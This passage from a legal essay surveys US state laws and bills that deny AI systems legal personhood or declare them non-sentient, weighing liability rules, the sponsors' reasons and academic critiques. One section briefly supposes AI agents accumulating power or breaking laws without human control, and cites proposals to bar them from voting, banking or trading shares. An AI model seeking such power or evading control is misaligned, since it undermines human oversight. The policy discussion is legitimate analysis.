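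Even this definition leaves some cases unclear. Liebman asks whether a judge could give a sentient robot a right to a power source but not a right to own property, and whether a city could tax AI systems. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which brings lawsuits on behalf of animals, challenged the Utah law in January 2025, arguing among other things that it violated the separation of powers. A trial court dismissed the case that May without ruling on that argument, because it found the dispute unsuitable for a court to resolve.

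Tennessee's law is the newest and the narrowest. The bill that Representative Michele Reneau and Senator Mark Pody filed in 2025 defined "human being", "life" and "natural person". It defined a human being as a living member of *Homo sapiens*, including the unborn from fertilisation onwards. LegiList's *SB 837* shows that the Senate removed all these definitions on 6 April 2026. The remaining text clarifies that "person", as used in the state's code, does not include AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware or any type of machine. The law took effect on 23 April. The law firm Orrick still describes it as excluding AI from all the original terms, which matches the original bill better than the enacted text.

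Tennessee's law, like North Dakota's, defines the word "person" as used in statutes. If Clara relied on a Tennessee statute that lets a "person" sue, she would lose. If she asked a judge to develop the common law, the definition would be a strong argument against her but would not expressly forbid the judge from doing so.

None of the four laws prevents software from running a company. Mary, the vet, could form a company in Idaho and let an AI system make its decisions, since the company would be the legal person and the system would have no rights of its own. The American legal scholar Linda Halsey argues that Idaho's ban conflicts with the personhood of such companies. The conflict is easy to avoid for an ordinary company with a human owner but harder for Bayern's company without members, because Idaho protects only entities it recognised before July 2022, and it is unclear whether a new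 kind of company would count.

### Bills that declare AI non-sentient

More recent bills deal only with AI and contain many more rules. The most detailed is the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which Republican representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in 2025. It would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under Ohio law and forbid anyone to consider them conscious or self-aware. An AI system could not marry a human or another AI system, own property, or serve as an officer, director or manager of a company. Anything it earned would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it.

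The ban on AI directors would prevent a company from openly appointing software to its board, but it would not stop a human director from approving whatever the software proposed. Argentina's draft also leaves this possible.

Ohio's bill would also determine who pays for accidents. Suppose the delivery robot had crushed Jonas's knee in Ohio. Any attempt to hold the robot liable would be void, but harm from an AI system would be "the responsibility of the owner or user who directed or employed the AI". Read literally, this imposes strict liability, so Jonas could recover all his losses from the operator, even one who had been careful. However, the next section provides that poor supervision "may constitute negligence", which would hardly matter if the operator had to pay anyway. A court would have to decide which rule the legislature meant.

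If the operator were a company with almost no money, Jonas could try to hold its parent company liable. He would have to show, for instance, that the parent had deliberately underfunded the operator to avoid paying damages. A rule like this might have helped the pedestrian in *Walkovszky v. Carlton*.

TechNet, a trade group whose members include leading AI companies, told legislators that these liability rules posed "an existential risk" to developers and that product liability law already covered bad design. Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) reports that Cory Scott, who heads a cybersecurity centre at Cleveland State University, disagreed about the existing law, saying it generally doesn't cover software because software isn't tangible property. Both thought the bill's definition of AI was too broad, and Scott said it would include spellcheckers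 and GPS navigation. Claggett promised to tighten the definition.

A Missouri bill and Wisconsin's Assembly Bill 959 contain similar declarations and prohibitions. The table compares them with the enacted laws.

| State | What happened to it | Effect on AI systems | What else it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | In force since July 2022 | Nobody may grant them personhood | Animals, nature, inanimate objects |
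| North Dakota | Enacted in 2023 | "Person" in state statutes does not include them | Animals, nature, inanimate objects |
| Utah | Enacted in March 2024 | No governmental entity may grant them personhood or recognise it | Animals, plants, land, water, weather and more |
| Tennessee | In force since April 2026 | "Person" in the state code does not include them | Other software and machines |
| Ohio (HB 469) | In a House committee, with no hearing listed after November 2025 | Non-sentient; no personhood, marriage, property or corporate office; owners or users responsible for harm | Nothing |
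| Missouri | Not enacted by September 2026 | Non-sentient, with a similar list of prohibitions | Nothing |
| Wisconsin (AB 959) | Lapsed at the end of the 2025–2026 session | Non-sentient; no personhood, marriage or property | Nothing |

The Wisconsin bill had a public hearing on 4 February 2026, six days after its introduction, but the Assembly never passed it. PRIA's *WI SB932* lists the matching Senate bill as failed, and LegiScan's *Wisconsin Legislature* shows that the session has ended. Ohio's bill had three hearings in the autumn of 2025, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* (2025). It will also lapse unless both chambers pass it before the two-year session ends on 31 December 2026. Most other state legislatures do not meet in the autumn, so the count of four enacted laws is unlikely to have changed since September.

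### The sponsors' reasons

Several sponsors gave religious reasons. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) quotes Pody as wanting the state to distinguish machines from "God-created life". Claggett appealed to the doctrine that humans are made in the image of God, and said that a talking donkey would still not be human. Nichols told the legal scholar Sital Kalantry by email that natural rights are rooted in human dignity and the Creator, "not algorithms". These reasons may explain why every human being should be a person, but not why companies are persons too.

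The practical reasons for these bills changed as their content did. In Idaho, AI was almost an afterthought. Nichols said the agricultural industry had come to her because it feared personhood for farm animals. The Idaho Freedom Foundation, a conservative group, supported the bill as a protection for the right to own animals, natural resources and technology. Walt Brooks, who sponsored Utah's law, accused environmentalists of using personhood as a weapon. Some of his opponents did hope to protect the shrinking Great Salt Lake by giving it rights.

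Nichols also gave her colleagues three examples of personhood being taken too far, and Liebman found all three misleading. One was a tree in Georgia that supposedly owns a house. According to local legend, a nineteenth-century deed gave the tree ownership of itself and the land within eight feet, but no court has ever ruled on this. Another was Sandra, an orangutan who Nichols said had kept her status as a person when she moved from Argentina to Florida, but an Argentine appeal court had already overturned that part of the ruling in her favour. The last was a planned robot brothel in Houston whose robots, she said, were about to get workers' rights. The city stopped the project, and Liebman found no sign that anybody had proposed such rights.

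Reneau's examples were more realistic. She mentioned companies that appoint AI chief executives, chatbots that people tried to run for public office, and suicides among people attached to AI companions. But Tennessee's definition of "person" does very little to prevent most of these. A company may still let software make its decisions, and a chatbot can harm a lonely teenager without being a legal person.

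The best practical reason for these laws is to keep companies liable for harm caused by their AI. Cody Maynard, who introduced a similar bill in Oklahoma, told SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* that he wanted to stop companies from shifting the blame for accidents onto AI. Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, opposes the reasoning behind the Idaho and Utah laws but agrees that AI systems should not be legal persons now. Like earlier critics of electronic persons, she expects injured people to recover more from a developer than from its AI system. She also rejects the claim that companies need protection from liability in order to innovate, because AI companies already have enormous funding and are developing new products rapidly.

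This is a good argument against electronic persons, but a law that only denies AI personhood does not make anybody pay. In Idaho, Jonas could not sue the robot, but he could not have done so before 2022 either. He would still have to find an operator or manufacturer who was liable under the ordinary rules. Kalantry describes a California law that addresses Maynard's worry more directly. It bars defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, and leaves open whether AI systems could ever be persons. The liability rules in Ohio's bill would help Jonas, and they would work equally well without its declaration about sentience.

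### The Wake Forest study

Liebman examined the hearings and debates on the Idaho and Utah bills and concluded that personhood has no stable legal meaning. In his view, legislators use the word to decide who matters. Across the two states, Republicans voted 162 to 5 for the bills, while Democrats voted 34 to 3 against them.

The statutes fit badly with both main theories of legal personhood. Idaho and Utah already forbid cruelty to animals, which creates the same problem that Kurki pointed out for the orthodox view. The bundle theory avoids that problem, but it has no sharp line between persons and non-persons, which the statutes rely on.

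The statutes are vague, as Liebman says, but not meaningless. A judge could reasonably read them as leaving existing protections alone while forbidding the general status that a human or a company has. Two Utah legislators seemed to have something like this in mind when they said the state could protect a lake, or even give it rights, without making it a person.

It is harder to support his broader claim that defining persons by excluding animals, nature and machines helps people justify violence against whatever they exclude, including other humans. He can cite the long history of comparing despised groups to animals. But the hearings only record what legislators said, so they can't show how the laws affected anyone's behaviour. His worry also applies more naturally to animals than to software.

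The party split may also have had more to do with animals and rivers than with AI. Tennessee's law covers only machines, and the House passed it 93 to 2, according to FastDemocracy. Republicans hold 75 of the 99 seats, so at least 18 Democrats must have voted for it. But the Senate, which has six Democrats, passed it 26 to 6, so party politics still played some part there.

Liebman concludes that judges should stop leaving questions of animal personhood to legislatures, because these two legislatures did not consider them carefully. The false examples in Idaho are good evidence of carelessness, but they do not show that judges would do better, particularly on questions about AI that depend on insurance and company law.

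### Whether the bans are premature

The AI Frontiers commentary argues that states should not rule out all legal rights and duties for AI, because nobody yet knows which ones would be useful for more advanced agents. It does not argue that today's chatbots should be legal persons. The options it would keep open include Salib and Goldstein's proposal for property and contract rights. It adds that a judge could threaten to cut off a lawbreaking agent's access to computing power.

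Like fines for robots, such threats would matter mainly for agents that nobody controls, and a legislature that wanted to give those agents a special status could repeal the ban first. An early ban does have modest drawbacks. Legislators might hesitate to vote for anything that opponents could call robot rights, and surveys suggest that such rights would be unpopular.

The benefits of a ban may be modest too. Banteka's study of American cases suggests that worrying about what judges might do is not absurd, but the study also gave judges little reason to recognise AI systems as persons.

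AI Frontiers recommends narrower laws, each aimed at a particular danger. A state could forbid marriages between humans and AI systems and refuse to recognise any performed elsewhere. To keep AI agents from accumulating power, it could bar them from voting, holding bank accounts or trading shares. It could also test a limited legal status on a small scale before deciding whether to extend it. Narrow laws would be easier to justify than a general ban, because legislators could say what harm each one was meant to prevent.

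Declaring that AI is not sentient is more troublesome than denying it personhood. Scientists disagree about whether a machine could be conscious, which a legislature cannot settle by vote, and Ohio's declaration would make courts ignore evidence on the question. A defender could reply that legislatures often tell courts to treat something as true for legal purposes, such as that a company is a person. But treating a company as a person doesn't stop anyone from finding out what it really is and does.

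If scientists later became confident that Ruth's robot could suffer, Idaho could forbid Daniel to torture it and still deny it personhood, as it does with dogs. In Ohio, a law protecting the robot because it could suffer would contradict the declaration, so legislators would have to amend the declaration first. Ohio's bill could block even protection from cruelty, the least unpopular of the robot rights in the survey by Lima and colleagues.

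### Not conscious, or not human

None of the four enacted laws mentions consciousness. Kalantry studied the Idaho and Utah debates, questioned both sponsors, and concluded that their test for personhood was whether something is genetically human. Both states protect embryos in their homicide laws, although an early embryo is not aware of anything. When she asked Brooks whether embryos were people, he answered that "pre-birth entities are persons". He expected AI to develop humanlike features eventually, but did not think this would make it a person.

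Lack of sentience cannot be the Ohio bill's real reason for denying AI systems personhood, although the bill declares them non-sentient immediately before doing so. The bill accepts companies as persons, and companies feel nothing. Claggett's remark about the donkey also suggests that he would exclude a machine however much it could think or feel.

If a lack of awareness justified excluding a machine, it would seem to justify excluding Anthony Bland and Theresa Campo Pearson too. Scott's suggested amendment would make this problem worse. He wanted Ohio to replace "sentience" with "consciousness" because animals are sentient, and he said consciousness conveys "autonomy, reflective thought, self-awareness". Baby Ella has none of these at six weeks. The bill is only about AI, so the amendment would not have threatened her rights, but the reasoning behind it would threaten them.

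Requiring a person to be human avoids this danger, and membership of the human community was the only ground that covered all the patients whose rights the courts had to consider. Liebman objects that this test lists who counts as a person without explaining why. The legal scholar Richard Cupp appeals to the human ability to make rules and agreements. Infants lack this ability, so he has to rely on what other humans can do, as the New York court did in the chimpanzee case.

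Kalantry thinks it is inconsistent to limit personhood to humans and then make an exception for companies. A legislator can answer that humans are persons for their own sake and companies because they are useful. This answer is coherent, but a legislator who gives it can no longer claim that only humans can be persons. Someone who wants to exclude AI must then show that making it a person would do more harm than good, which is what the argument from liability is meant to show. They must also say what to do if a machine could suffer.

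The sponsors claim both that every human being is entitled to be a person and that nothing else is, apart from companies and similar bodies. Bland required only the first claim. A state could guarantee personhood to every living human, conscious or not, without deciding what it would owe to a conscious machine.
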